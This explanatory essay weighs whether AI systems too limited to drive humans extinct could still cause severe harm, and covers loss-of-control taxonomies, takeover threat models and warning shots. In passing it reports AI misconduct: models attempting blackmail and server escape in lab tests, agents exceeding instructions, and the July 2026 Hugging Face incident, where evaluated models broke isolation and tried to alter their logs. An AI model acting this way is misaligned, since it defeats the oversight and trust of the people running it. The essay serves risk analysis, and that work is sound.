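# Whether simple AI systems could cause severe harm without being able to drive humans to extinction

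## Severe harm, extinction and limited AI systems: what the terms mean

AI systems already harm people, mostly on a small scale. The AI Incident Database, a public register, lists more than a thousand cases in which a system caused harm or nearly did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). At the other extreme, some researchers argue that a future system could kill everyone. Between these extremes are events such as a cyberattack that closes a country's hospitals or an engineered epidemic with a million victims. The question is whether AI systems that are unable to drive humans to extinction could still cause harm on that scale.

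People who answer yes are claiming both that limited systems can do severe harm and that they cannot cause extinction. These claims need separate evidence. One well-documented route to a billion-dollar disaster would be enough to show that limited systems can do severe harm. Showing that they cannot cause extinction requires ruling out every route, including those nobody has thought of yet, so a person can be confident about the first claim and quite unsure about the second.

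A limited system is an AI or automated system that could not kill or permanently disempower all of humanity, however capable it is otherwise. A takeover-capable system could, alone or with copies of itself, take lasting control from humanity. By definition, then, a limited system cannot wipe people out by its own efforts. The definitions don't settle which real systems are limited, or whether a limited system could start something, such as a nuclear war, that people then escalate until humanity is extinct.

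Severe harm short of extinction has fit awkwardly into AI safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) shows that researchers and organisations often define the field by catastrophic harm from future systems. It argues that the field should cover every harm from AI, partly because how a field is defined affects which research gets priority and which experts policymakers hear. If the field covered only threats to human survival, a system that could kill at most a hundred thousand people would hardly count as a safety problem.

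### From local harm to extinction

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, gave a much-used benchmark for the upper part of the scale. They count an event, such as an influenza pandemic, as a global catastrophe if it causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, even if some region escapes unscathed. A major earthquake that causes 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage does not qualify. They leave the definition vague between those points because they see no need for a precise cut-off. Their list of past global catastrophes includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

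Severe harm starts much lower, at many deaths or about a billion dollars of damage, which is close to the thresholds in some laws and company policies. A disaster that causes two billion dollars of damage is therefore severe, even though it is far from global.

| Outcome | Rough size | Can humanity recover? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local harm | Anything below severe harm | Yes | A self-driving car hits a pedestrian |
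| Severe harm | Many deaths, or more than about $1 billion | Yes | A cyberattack keeps a region's hospitals offline for weeks |
| Global catastrophe | About 10 million deaths or $10 trillion | Yes, perhaps slowly | The 1918 influenza pandemic |
| Existential catastrophe | Most of humanity's future prospects | No | A worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove |
| Extinction (the extreme case of existential catastrophe) | Everyone | No | An event with no survivors |

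Other writers set different thresholds. Grey and Segerie reserve "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, currently more than 800 million people. Their figure includes people who are affected but not killed, so it can't be compared directly with 10 million deaths. Still, two documents that both warn of catastrophic risk may be describing events of very different sizes.

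Bostrom and Ćirković define an existential risk as one that threatens either the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or a permanent and drastic fall in its quality of life, compared with what would otherwise have been possible. People could therefore survive an existential catastrophe. The most important such case for AI is permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never regain a real say over their future. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that even an irrecoverable loss of control to AI would not always end in extinction, and could instead lock in anything from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

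Causing human extinction requires killing every last group of survivors, whereas permanently disempowering humanity requires holding on to power indefinitely and could leave most people alive and even comfortable. Evidence that extinction is hard to cause is therefore not, by itself, evidence that permanent disempowerment is hard to cause.

How much the distinction between recoverable and unrecoverable events matters depends on values as well as facts. Bostrom and Ćirković note that it depends heavily on how much one cares about people who might exist in the future. Someone who gives them full weight will think extinction vastly worse than a plague that kills half of humanity, while someone who cares mainly about people now alive will see a much smaller gap and have more reason to worry about the events in the middle of the table.

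### Capability, damage and control

Discussions of "powerful" AI tend to conflate how capable a system is, how much damage it can do and whether people can stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them in specific conditions. Its glossary defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it.

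How much damage an AI system can do depends heavily on its surroundings. Bengio and colleagues point to the processes the system touches, its channels for affecting the world and its authorisations to act. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, call the channels affordances and the authorisations permissions. For example, an email account is an affordance, and being allowed to send messages without asking anyone is a permission.

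Each of the three properties can change without the others changing. If a chess program improves from club level to beating every grandmaster, it becomes much more capable, but it can do no more damage than before and is just as easy to switch off.

The damage a program can cause depends partly on where it is used. When software that schedules a shop's deliveries fails, parcels arrive late. If a city uses the same software to send out ambulances, the same fault may kill people. The software is no more capable in the second job, and staff can turn it off just as easily.

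Control can also vary almost on its own. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it. If the company publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and nobody can recall them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes the risks as spreading irreversibly from that point. Publication doesn't make the model more capable, and the worst harm that a single use could cause may stay the same. But users can remove a published model's safeguards fairly easily, so the expected damage tends to rise as control falls. On common benchmarks, open-weight models trail the frontier by an estimated 3 to 12 months. If that lag holds, an ability that a company can withdraw today will be impossible to recall in about a year.

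### Two senses of "simple"

"Simple" can mean narrow AI and ordinary software. Narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results, classifying animal species or playing chess. Some narrow models specialise in biological or chemical data, and a malicious user could do far more harm with a good one than with a chess program. Ordinary software may involve no learning, as with a program that trades shares by fixed rules, but it is relevant here because people put such programs in charge of important systems.

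"Simple" can also describe a general-purpose model, which performs many kinds of task but is not capable of takeover. Such a model is simple only in comparison with a system that is. The word does not mean "weak" when applied to the general models of late 2026, which are very capable. Casper and Mindermann report that models now outperform PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical misuse, and that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities discovered in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent.

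Classing these models as limited systems is a judgement that can go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues held that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, partly because AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision, kept failing on longer tasks. Even by their own figures, that reason would not hold for long, because the length of task that agents could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By July, Casper and Mindermann called control-undermining behaviour a major practical challenge for safety testing. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, nonetheless found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. Today's general models probably fall short of being able to take over, but by a smaller margin than at the start of the year.

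A system can be both very capable and limited because its capabilities are jagged, meaning it is very strong at some tasks and weak at others. Bengio and colleagues noted that leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions while still failing at some seemingly simple tasks. Takeover would probably require many abilities used together over a long period in the real world, but a disaster might require only one, such as hacking, if a person or an institution supplied the rest.

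### Threat models, misalignment and loss of control

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system, an actor and a setting could together produce a given harm. In security testing, Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain, it specifies an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For example, a threat model might describe how a gang seeking a ransom could use an AI model that finds software flaws to attack a hospital network running on old machines. Writing down the steps gives others something to test, which the bare statement that AI could cause a catastrophe does not. In this case, they could check whether the AI model finds flaws the gang would have missed and whether the hospital's backups work.

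That gang fully controls its tool. Other threat models start from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. A system does not have to be very intelligent to be misaligned. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The same error could cause harm in a system with more important tasks.

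Misalignment is one way for people to lose control of a system, though writers disagree about what counts as "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues use the term only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They also distinguish AI that actively undermines control from societies that passively give up control by relying too much on AI, and the Singapore Consensus counts both as loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models uses a looser definition, under which humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Read literally, this would include many ordinary software failures.

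Stix and colleagues responded to this confusion by proposing three degrees, based on an event's severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has begun).

A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. In one case, a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In another, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Both caused far less damage than Stix and colleagues' threshold for loss of control, which is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. They took that figure from a US government threshold for national-level events and adjusted it for inflation.

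Bounded loss of control is an event in which AI does great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. In one published scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow drastically, and people eventually take the systems offline. Most of the concrete scenarios that Stix and colleagues gathered from the literature are bounded. Strict loss of control is an event of the greatest severity that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction.

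The scheme does not handle permanent disempowerment well. Stix and colleagues leave it out as too uncertain, and they use a single estimate of economic loss to represent both severity and persistence. An outcome that is permanent but kills no one, and perhaps causes no economic loss, has no obvious place on such a graph. Gruetzemacher's division does cover this outcome, because it separates events only by whether regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher also argues that better security, including physical shutdown mechanisms for energy infrastructure, could move some scenarios from impossible to extremely costly. If that is right, whether a model counts as limited or takeover-capable depends partly on the defences around it.

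### Four views

Researchers hold four broad views on how limited AI systems relate to the worst outcomes, and a person can hold more than one. Some think harm rises by degrees, so that each gain in capability increases the worst harm a system could plausibly cause, and severe harm becomes possible well before extinction does. Others think extinction risk begins at a threshold. A system below it might cause terrible accidents but could not end humanity, while one above it might end humanity with little prior warning. Grey and Segerie outline both patterns, a long period of potential catastrophes and a sudden emergence of existential risk, and treat which one occurs as depending on how AI development unfolds.

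Another view is that AI systems too limited to take over could still cause an existential catastrophe, by setting off a war or weakening human institutions over decades. Some researchers judge a system's danger mainly by where people use it. For them, a mediocre program that runs a power grid can deserve more concern than a highly capable one that isn't connected to anything.

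## The view that harm grows by degrees as AI improves

People who think that harm grows by degrees as AI improves argue that a system may need only one dangerous ability to help cause a disaster, but would need many at once to wipe out humanity. They therefore expect developers to build systems that can help cause disasters before they build one that could cause extinction.

*AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, addresses readers who doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do almost everything humans can) is near. It argues that an expert who wants to make a new biological weapon doesn't need AGI, only a model that is very good at biology. Carrying out large cyberattacks or helping an amateur build a dirty bomb doesn't require AGI either. The article compares such a model to a toddler with a gun, who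 is deadly without being clever. It does tie loss of control to AGI, so someone could accept its argument about weapons and still believe that weaker systems will never escape human control.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) contains an early version of this view. It describes how small examples of each risk might escalate into catastrophes. In one example, researchers changed a model that designed non-toxic drug molecules so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. The model could not plan a takeover, and people would have had to make and release the chemicals themselves.

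Their fictional story about bioterrorism shows how the escalation is supposed to work. An extremist group has the motive and patience to engineer a virus, but has failed for years because it lacks expertise. Then someone leaks a biology model that supplies the expertise. The model adds only that, and the group plans the release itself. Millions of people die.

### Why weaker systems might do harm first

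AI capabilities are uneven, and Transformer expects the first society-wide harms to come from systems "superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else". In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that leading systems struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. A human attacker using such a system can correct its errors, but a system trying to defeat humanity alone would have nobody to correct them.

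In *The bullseye framework*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argues that AI systems will keep some weaknesses because developers remove only the flaws that hurt a system at its intended work, just as Bobby Fischer could keep his conspiracy theories because they never hurt his chess. Nobody trains AI to conquer the planet, so titotal thinks it would probably be bad at that. One commenter replied that companies will train AI in planning, persuasion, cybersecurity, engineering and running large organisations, which are much the same skills that a takeover would require. This is a good reply, because uneven abilities protect people from takeover only if AI is weak at something that takeover requires and customers don't want.

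The number of people using AI also matters. At least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. If one in ten million of them wanted to kill on a large scale, that would be at least 70 people, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that one would be enough. They add that the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. If nine of ten research groups keep a dangerous biology model private, the tenth can still publish it.

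Most people with harmful plans also want something less than world domination. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) observes that few people would choose to rule the world, but plenty would like to seize a country or a billion-dollar company. These goals are easier, so AI should put them within reach earlier and for more people. However, a large number of users does not show how many of their attempts would succeed.

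That essay mainly argues that faulty systems will act before competent ones, much as the video-game character Leeroy Jenkins charges into a fight before the rest of his team is ready. If many AI systems secretly want to take over, and each has to guess how long it must prepare, the most overconfident one will attack first and will probably fail.

titotal built a toy model of this. A thousand systems each estimate how many years of preparation they need. Their guesses average 10 years, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 2 years, so about two thirds of them fall between 8 and 12. Over repeated runs, the first attack most often came at about 3.8 years and never came close to 10. In another version, developers released systems one after another over five years, and the later ones needed less time and estimated it better. Across 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years,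 and the median error was 7.6 years of missing preparation.

The result depends on how many systems are guessing. In the simple version, the first attack is fully prepared only if every system guesses 10 years or more, and each has an even chance of doing so. This happens about once in a thousand runs with ten systems, and once in eight with three. titotal thinks it unlikely that there would be so few systems, especially if successive versions of a model count separately. But copies of one model would probably make similar mistakes. If a thousand copies all made the same guess, they would behave like a single system in the toy model, and their number would not make an underprepared first attack more likely. The result therefore depends on how many systems make independent errors, and that number could be small if a few companies train most of the leading models.

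Competent systems can also attack first under some settings. titotal tried spreading the releases over 50 years and assuming the earliest systems needed 100 years to prepare. Those systems were still preparing when much better ones arrived, which needed only a year to prepare and estimated that time accurately. When titotal cut the 100 years to 70, the first attack was premature again. titotal also concedes that the argument would fail if AI jumped very quickly from harmless to world-destroying, though flawed systems might still attack before the jump.

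The toy model does not include the amount of damage, so it is of limited use for judging severe harm. A premature attack might kill thousands of people, or it might achieve as little as ChaosGPT did. Hendrycks and colleagues describe that case, in which an open-source project turned GPT-4 into an agent told to "destroy humanity". The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but achieved nothing else because it could not plan far ahead, hack computers or spread.

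titotal extends the reasoning to people and to honest mistakes. A group that believes the hype about its AI weapons will attack before a group that tests them properly. A well-meaning system could also misread a label and send smallpox to a food laboratory. These versions do not depend on whether a misaligned system would choose to act or to wait, so they are on firmer ground.

### A worked example

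The chance of a disaster depends partly on whether it needs one thing to happen or many. As an invented example, suppose five independent routes to severe harm, such as a cyberattack or an engineered epidemic, each have a 10 percent chance of succeeding over some period. The chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41 percent.

Now suppose that extinction requires four independent conditions (the research organisation RAND proposes a list of four), and that each also has a 10 percent chance. The chance that all four hold is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 percent. Severe harm is then about 4,100 times as likely as extinction, even though each route and each condition has the same 10 percent chance.

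Researchers disagree about whether extinction has this structure. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short explainer, contrasts the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose model of AI catastrophe requires six conditions to hold together, with the researcher Nate Soares, who thinks any one of several could be enough. If Soares is right, the calculation for extinction should look more like the one for severe harm. Routes to severe harm also have several steps, since an attacker needs a motive as well as a tool. If each of the five routes needed two independent conditions at 10 percent, the chance of severe harm would fall from 41 percent to about 5 percent. If extinction also had five routes, each needing four such conditions, its chance would rise to 0.05 percent, and severe harm would still be about a hundred times as likely.

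The assumption of independence makes a much bigger difference. The routes and conditions might all depend on one general ability, so that a system good enough for one is usually good enough for the others. The table keeps every individual chance at 10 percent and changes only how closely the routes and conditions are linked.

| How the chances are linked | At least one of five routes to severe harm | All four conditions for extinction | Severe harm is likelier by a factor of |
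|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.01% | about 4,100 |
| Partly driven by one general ability | 24% | 2.4% | 10 |
| Entirely driven by one general ability | 10% | 10% | 1 |

The middle row assumes a 10 percent chance that AI reaches a high level of general ability. If it does, each route and each condition has a 70 percent chance, and if it doesn't, each has about a 3 percent chance. This makes extinction 240 times as likely as in the top row. In the bottom row, either all the routes and conditions occur or none do, so the gap disappears.

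### Whether AI abilities rise together

The commenter who criticised *The bullseye framework* expected the abilities needed for takeover to be "highly correlated" in general-purpose AI. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas a person usually improves in only a few areas each year. Another commenter replied that people with high general intelligence also do better at most tasks, but nobody is in the top 0.1 percent at all of them. This commenter compared the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to a child growing from age 10 to 20, and said specialisation matters more among adults.

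By the end, both commenters accepted that an unspecialised AI could overtake the best human specialist in every field. The second still argued that it would also have to beat specialised AI systems, many of them used by its opponents.

Test scores mostly support the idea that abilities rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for 75 percent of the variation. A factor is a hidden quantity that statisticians infer from scores that move together, as psychologists infer general intelligence from human test results. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar pattern in a leaderboard from July 2026. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and the leading factor accounted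 for 74.5 percent of their shared variation.

Part of this is because newer models are better at everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the leading factor's share fell to 59.6 percent, though the estimate is so uncertain that the real fall could be zero. The adjustment would be useful to a buyer comparing this month's models, but it is of little help in judging the gradient view, which depends on whether dangerous abilities arrive together over time.

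AI models show some signs of specialising. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92 percent of the variation on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 percent among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The later group had only four models, so this is weak evidence. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a single capability number predicts most scores well, even though one model can lead in coding and another in handling images. In Zhu's data, too, a single index explained 77 percent of the variation in scores on economically useful tasks, and using several factors improved predictions only slightly.

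These results make the top row of the table hard to defend for general-purpose models, but they don't establish the bottom row. The benchmarks in Zhu's study cover professional tasks, academic knowledge and coding, and none tests whether a model could keep power stations and factories running without people. Abilities that improve together can also become good enough at different times, just as growing children learn to walk years before they can ride a bicycle.

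The gradient view can therefore hold without independence, but its defenders need another argument. They could show that extinction requires much more general ability than severe harm does. It must require at least as much, since a system that could kill everyone could also kill a million people. How much earlier severe harm becomes possible depends on the size of the gap and how fast developers close it. If extinction took eight times the ability, and ability doubled every year, severe harm would be possible three years earlier. If ability doubled every four months, it would be possible one year earlier.

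The other option is to show that extinction requires something that general ability doesn't supply, such as control of physical equipment or a motive to kill everyone. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In its contained simulations, risk differed between similarly capable models, and capability alone could not explain it. If extinction does have such a requirement, a model could be able to cause severe harm but not extinction, even if all its skills improved together.

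### Possible, first, and smooth

People who say harm grows by degrees may mean that AI needs less capability to cause severe harm than to cause extinction, that severe harm will come before extinction, or that harm grows smoothly as capability grows. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The claim about possibility is the easiest to support, because it needs only one convincing case, even if nobody has used the system for harm. The toxic-molecule experiment partly supports it. The experiment shows that a narrow model can supply a dangerous design, but not that the remaining steps to mass killing are feasible.

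Even if AI could cause severe harm at a lower level of capability than extinction would require, the severe harm might not happen first. The people able to cause it might not want to, defenders might stop them, or developers might move from one level to the next within weeks. The argument from the number of users and the Leeroy Jenkins argument are both about timing, and both are weaker if progress is that fast.

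Whether smaller disasters come first matters because an early one would give people a chance to respond. *Preparing for a warning shot* points out that early AI safety arguments often assumed there would be no such chance, and that uneven capabilities and slower progress have weakened this assumption. titotal imagines a flawed AI that kills ten million people before someone stops it. The resulting regulation and security could raise the difficulty of takeover faster than AI improved. A commenter objected that people would build a more capable system next, as they have after every system so far. An early disaster therefore would not prove that extinction was far off.

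The claim that harm grows smoothly is the hardest to support, and the unevenness of AI abilities across tasks counts against it. When a model gains one dangerous ability, the worst harm it could plausibly cause might jump from thousands of dollars lost to millions of deaths, while its average test score hardly changes. Large improvements in translation might then add nothing to the worst plausible harm for years. Harm would rise in steps, even if severe harm still came long before extinction. Even if harm did rise smoothly with capability, it could rise suddenly over time if capability jumped.

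A small increase in how easily a disease spreads can have a very large effect. An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects slightly fewer than one other on average, but it can keep growing if the number is slightly above one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the omicron variant of COVID-19 had infected half of Europe 100 days after scientists detected it. A modest gain in a pathogen designer's skill could make the difference between a local outbreak and a pandemic.

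## The view that extinction risk begins at a threshold

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a halt to frontier AI development, argue that extinction risk begins when an AI system becomes able to defeat all of humanity. Below this point, they think even large improvements in capability may add little to the risk. They make this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in *Will there be warning shots?* on the book's website. Their main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at every kind of mental work.

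They argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. Brains grew for millions of years without getting anyone nearer to the moon, and then people walked on it twelve years after the first satellite. Anyone trying to predict the landing from the distance covered so far would have learned nothing until almost the end.

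The comparison is about progress towards one goal, so it doesn't rule out a lot of other damage along the way. For example, early humans could burn down a forest even though they couldn't leave the ground.

Steady improvement can produce a threshold. Suppose a takeover requires 100 successful steps in a row, while a lesser disaster requires 10.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of the 10-step disaster | Chance of the 100-step takeover |
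|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each step is only nine percentage points more reliable in the third row than in the first, yet the chance of takeover rises from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three. Real plans allow second attempts, so a less reliable system could succeed, but the chance of takeover would still rise steeply. The disaster is more likely than the takeover in every row, which fits the gradient view's claim that severe harm becomes possible first. However, people who had lived through several such disasters would not know from that alone whether their AI systems were as reliable as those in the first row or the third.

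A system in the third row would still fail in most of its attempts, and people would survive those failures. Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a superintelligence to fail that often. They think it would not make the kind of clumsy mistake that lets people shut it down at the last moment, and a less capable misaligned system might wait until its chances improved. Once a system can defeat humanity, developers can't study a safety failure and try again, so their safety methods have to work on the first such system they build.

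### What weaker AI could still do

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AI could cause disasters. They think any disaster that people survive would almost have to come from a much less intelligent system. They give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that "decimates the population", which taken literally means a tenth of humanity. They are unsure whether such events will happen, but they mostly agree with the gradient view that severe harm is possible. They disagree with many of its supporters about what people could learn from a disaster.

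In the bioweapon example, the AI follows a human's instructions. The attack would show that people can kill with AI, but it would be little evidence of whether a far more capable system would obey anyone. Surviving the attack also wouldn't show that humanity could survive an opponent that planned better than any terrorist.

A disaster caused by misalignment would be more informative. If developers use the same training methods on weak and strong systems, a failure in the weak ones is a reason to trust those methods less. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly worry that people won't draw that conclusion. They point out that AI models have already tried to blackmail their operators and escape from servers in laboratory tests, and that most people paid little attention, partly because each case was rare or contrived or might have been role-play. They expect people to treat it as old news when a later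 model tries a little harder. This is a claim about how people react, and such failures would still be evidence of misalignment even if people ignored them.

They also think a disaster could lead companies to build more capable AI. After the bioweapon attack, AI companies might say that the real danger was always terrorists, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have noticed the trick. Both arguments could be correct about the attack, and a better model might well refuse the next terrorist, but building it would still bring AI closer to the threshold.

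The threshold view is compatible with smaller disasters, though people sometimes treat the prospect of them as a refutation. An AI about as capable as a human might start a war for foolish reasons, lose it and frighten governments into action. That would make people less likely to build an uncontrollable system, but they still wouldn't get a second chance if they built one.

### How long the middle period might last

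People would have time to learn from the first AI disasters and pass laws if the first system capable of takeover came decades later, but the gap could be much shorter. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon by finding how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

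At that rate, a sixteenfold gap in time horizon, or four doublings, would close in about 14 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would take 28 months.

Time horizon is not a measure of takeover ability, and nobody knows whether the gap between severe harm and extinction is sixteenfold on this scale or on any other. One of the measure's main developers has listed its limitations (METR, 2026). Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by sight than for software tasks, and one leading model could manage only about two minutes' worth of real-world coffee-making. The measure's tasks were also self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with others, and a takeover would involve opponents as well.

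METR's measure also leaves out the level of reliability that matters most in the table above. A model that succeeds half the time at each of 100 steps has almost no chance of completing them all. According to the January list, measuring the length of task that models complete 99 percent of the time would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. METR's original paper used only about 170 tasks in total.

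Whether the software trend carries over to other work is disputed. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts built on METR's benchmark greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, which is messier than the benchmark's tasks.

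Naam relies partly on OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that by October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a time horizon of roughly three hours in real work, about a ninth of METR's highest figure. If the ratio stayed the same, the time horizon in real work would trail the benchmark by about 11 months, but the middle period would be just as short once it began.

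The same figures show fast growth. In March the agents completed 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 percent of tasks twice as long. At that level of success, the length of the tasks they could handle more than doubled in seven months. Naam finds that growth was much slower at the stricter standard of 80 percent success, and that the gap between real work and the forecasts is widening. If a takeover requires high reliability, the stricter standard is more relevant, and the middle period could last well beyond 14 months.

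Progress also appears to be accelerating. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

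If AI keeps speeding up its own development, later doublings will take less time than earlier ones. If each took a fifth less time than the one before, four doublings would take under 11 months instead of 14. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* reports that Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, reacted to METR's assessment by saying he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. Few legislatures could investigate a disaster and pass a major law in that time.

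### Eight conditions for a useful warning shot

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI event that could prompt protective action. Researchers who support MIRI's call for a halt have proposed eight conditions that such an event would have to meet before it led people to prevent superintelligence.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible, given what people now know |
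| Timely | It happens while prevention is still possible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression |
| Sudden | The harm arrives quickly, so people don't get used to it |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds need to change |
| Attributed to AI | People believe AI caused it, whether or not it did |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development |
| Response available | Someone has a workable policy ready and is promoting it |

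The researchers applied the first seven to several kinds of disaster. They left out the eighth because it depends on what campaigners and officials have prepared, and very little on the disaster itself.

A pandemic caused with AI's help would be sudden and horrifying, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved. They still disagree about where COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza began. A pathogen designed with AI might look just like one designed without it. The company that ran the model might have no record of the conversations or might hide them, and a careful attacker would split the work between accounts or use a model that no company monitors. A pandemic could also occupy governments for years without slowing AI development much. Doctors would probably be using AI to fight the disease, which would make a backlash against AI less likely.

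Military uses of AI make worse warnings about the dangers of advanced AI, mainly because armies want them. The US military began developing its Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help find targets, in 2017, and an estimated 80,000 personnel now use it. Such systems improve gradually and mostly in secret, so no single moment shocks the public. Armed robots are much more vivid, and in April 2026 Ukraine captured a position using only unmanned machines. But Ukraine also credits robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30 percent, which gives other countries a reason to buy them. If police used armed robots against a crowd, people might blame the police or the manufacturer and give little thought to the companies developing advanced AI. A sudden improvement in drone software might alarm generals, but they would probably respond by ordering more of it.

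An attack on infrastructure is easier to connect to AI, since agents leave signs such as changing code faster than a person could. It also affects people directly. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021, without touching the pipeline's controls, the company stopped pumping fuel and drivers across the south-eastern United States began panic buying. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but only for a few hours, and it made little impression outside the security field. Because such attacks are familiar, another one might not surprise anyone. Companies would offer AI as the defence, and if a hostile country were responsible, the public would probably direct its anger at that country.

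The researchers conclude that there may never be a warning shot that produces an adequate response. However, they count a response as adequate only if it restrains the development of superintelligence. If a cyberattack led hospitals to replace their old machines, or a pandemic led to better disease monitoring, neither response would count, even though people would be safer. Those would be the right responses for someone worried about severe harm from limited systems.

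### The COVID-19 comparison

COVID-19 caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, and governments have still done little of the cheap preparation that could limit the next pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring wastewater. Yudkowsky and Soares focus on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious. They argue that even a small chance that such work had killed millions should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, especially since few scientists do them and the benefits have been negligible. As of August 2025, the research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it. Soares had already used the pandemic to argue that governments would fail to respond well to AI in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022).

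Uncertainty about the cause of COVID-19 gave governments a reason, or at least an excuse, to leave laboratories alone. The comparison is therefore strongest for an AI-assisted pandemic whose origin nobody can establish. It is weaker for other AI disasters. If a company's records showed its agents attacking a hospital, for example, governments would find that excuse harder to use.

### The response to a real incident

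OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models in a cybersecurity evaluation got past the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did no major damage, but AI was clearly responsible.

Years earlier, a contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* had predicted that AI systems would fail on a large scale in ways that looked like malice, and then try to hide it. The contributor expected such events to convince most people that there was a serious problem. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, which describes the agents' attempts to alter their activity logs, also lists what people did next:

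- On July 28, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development.
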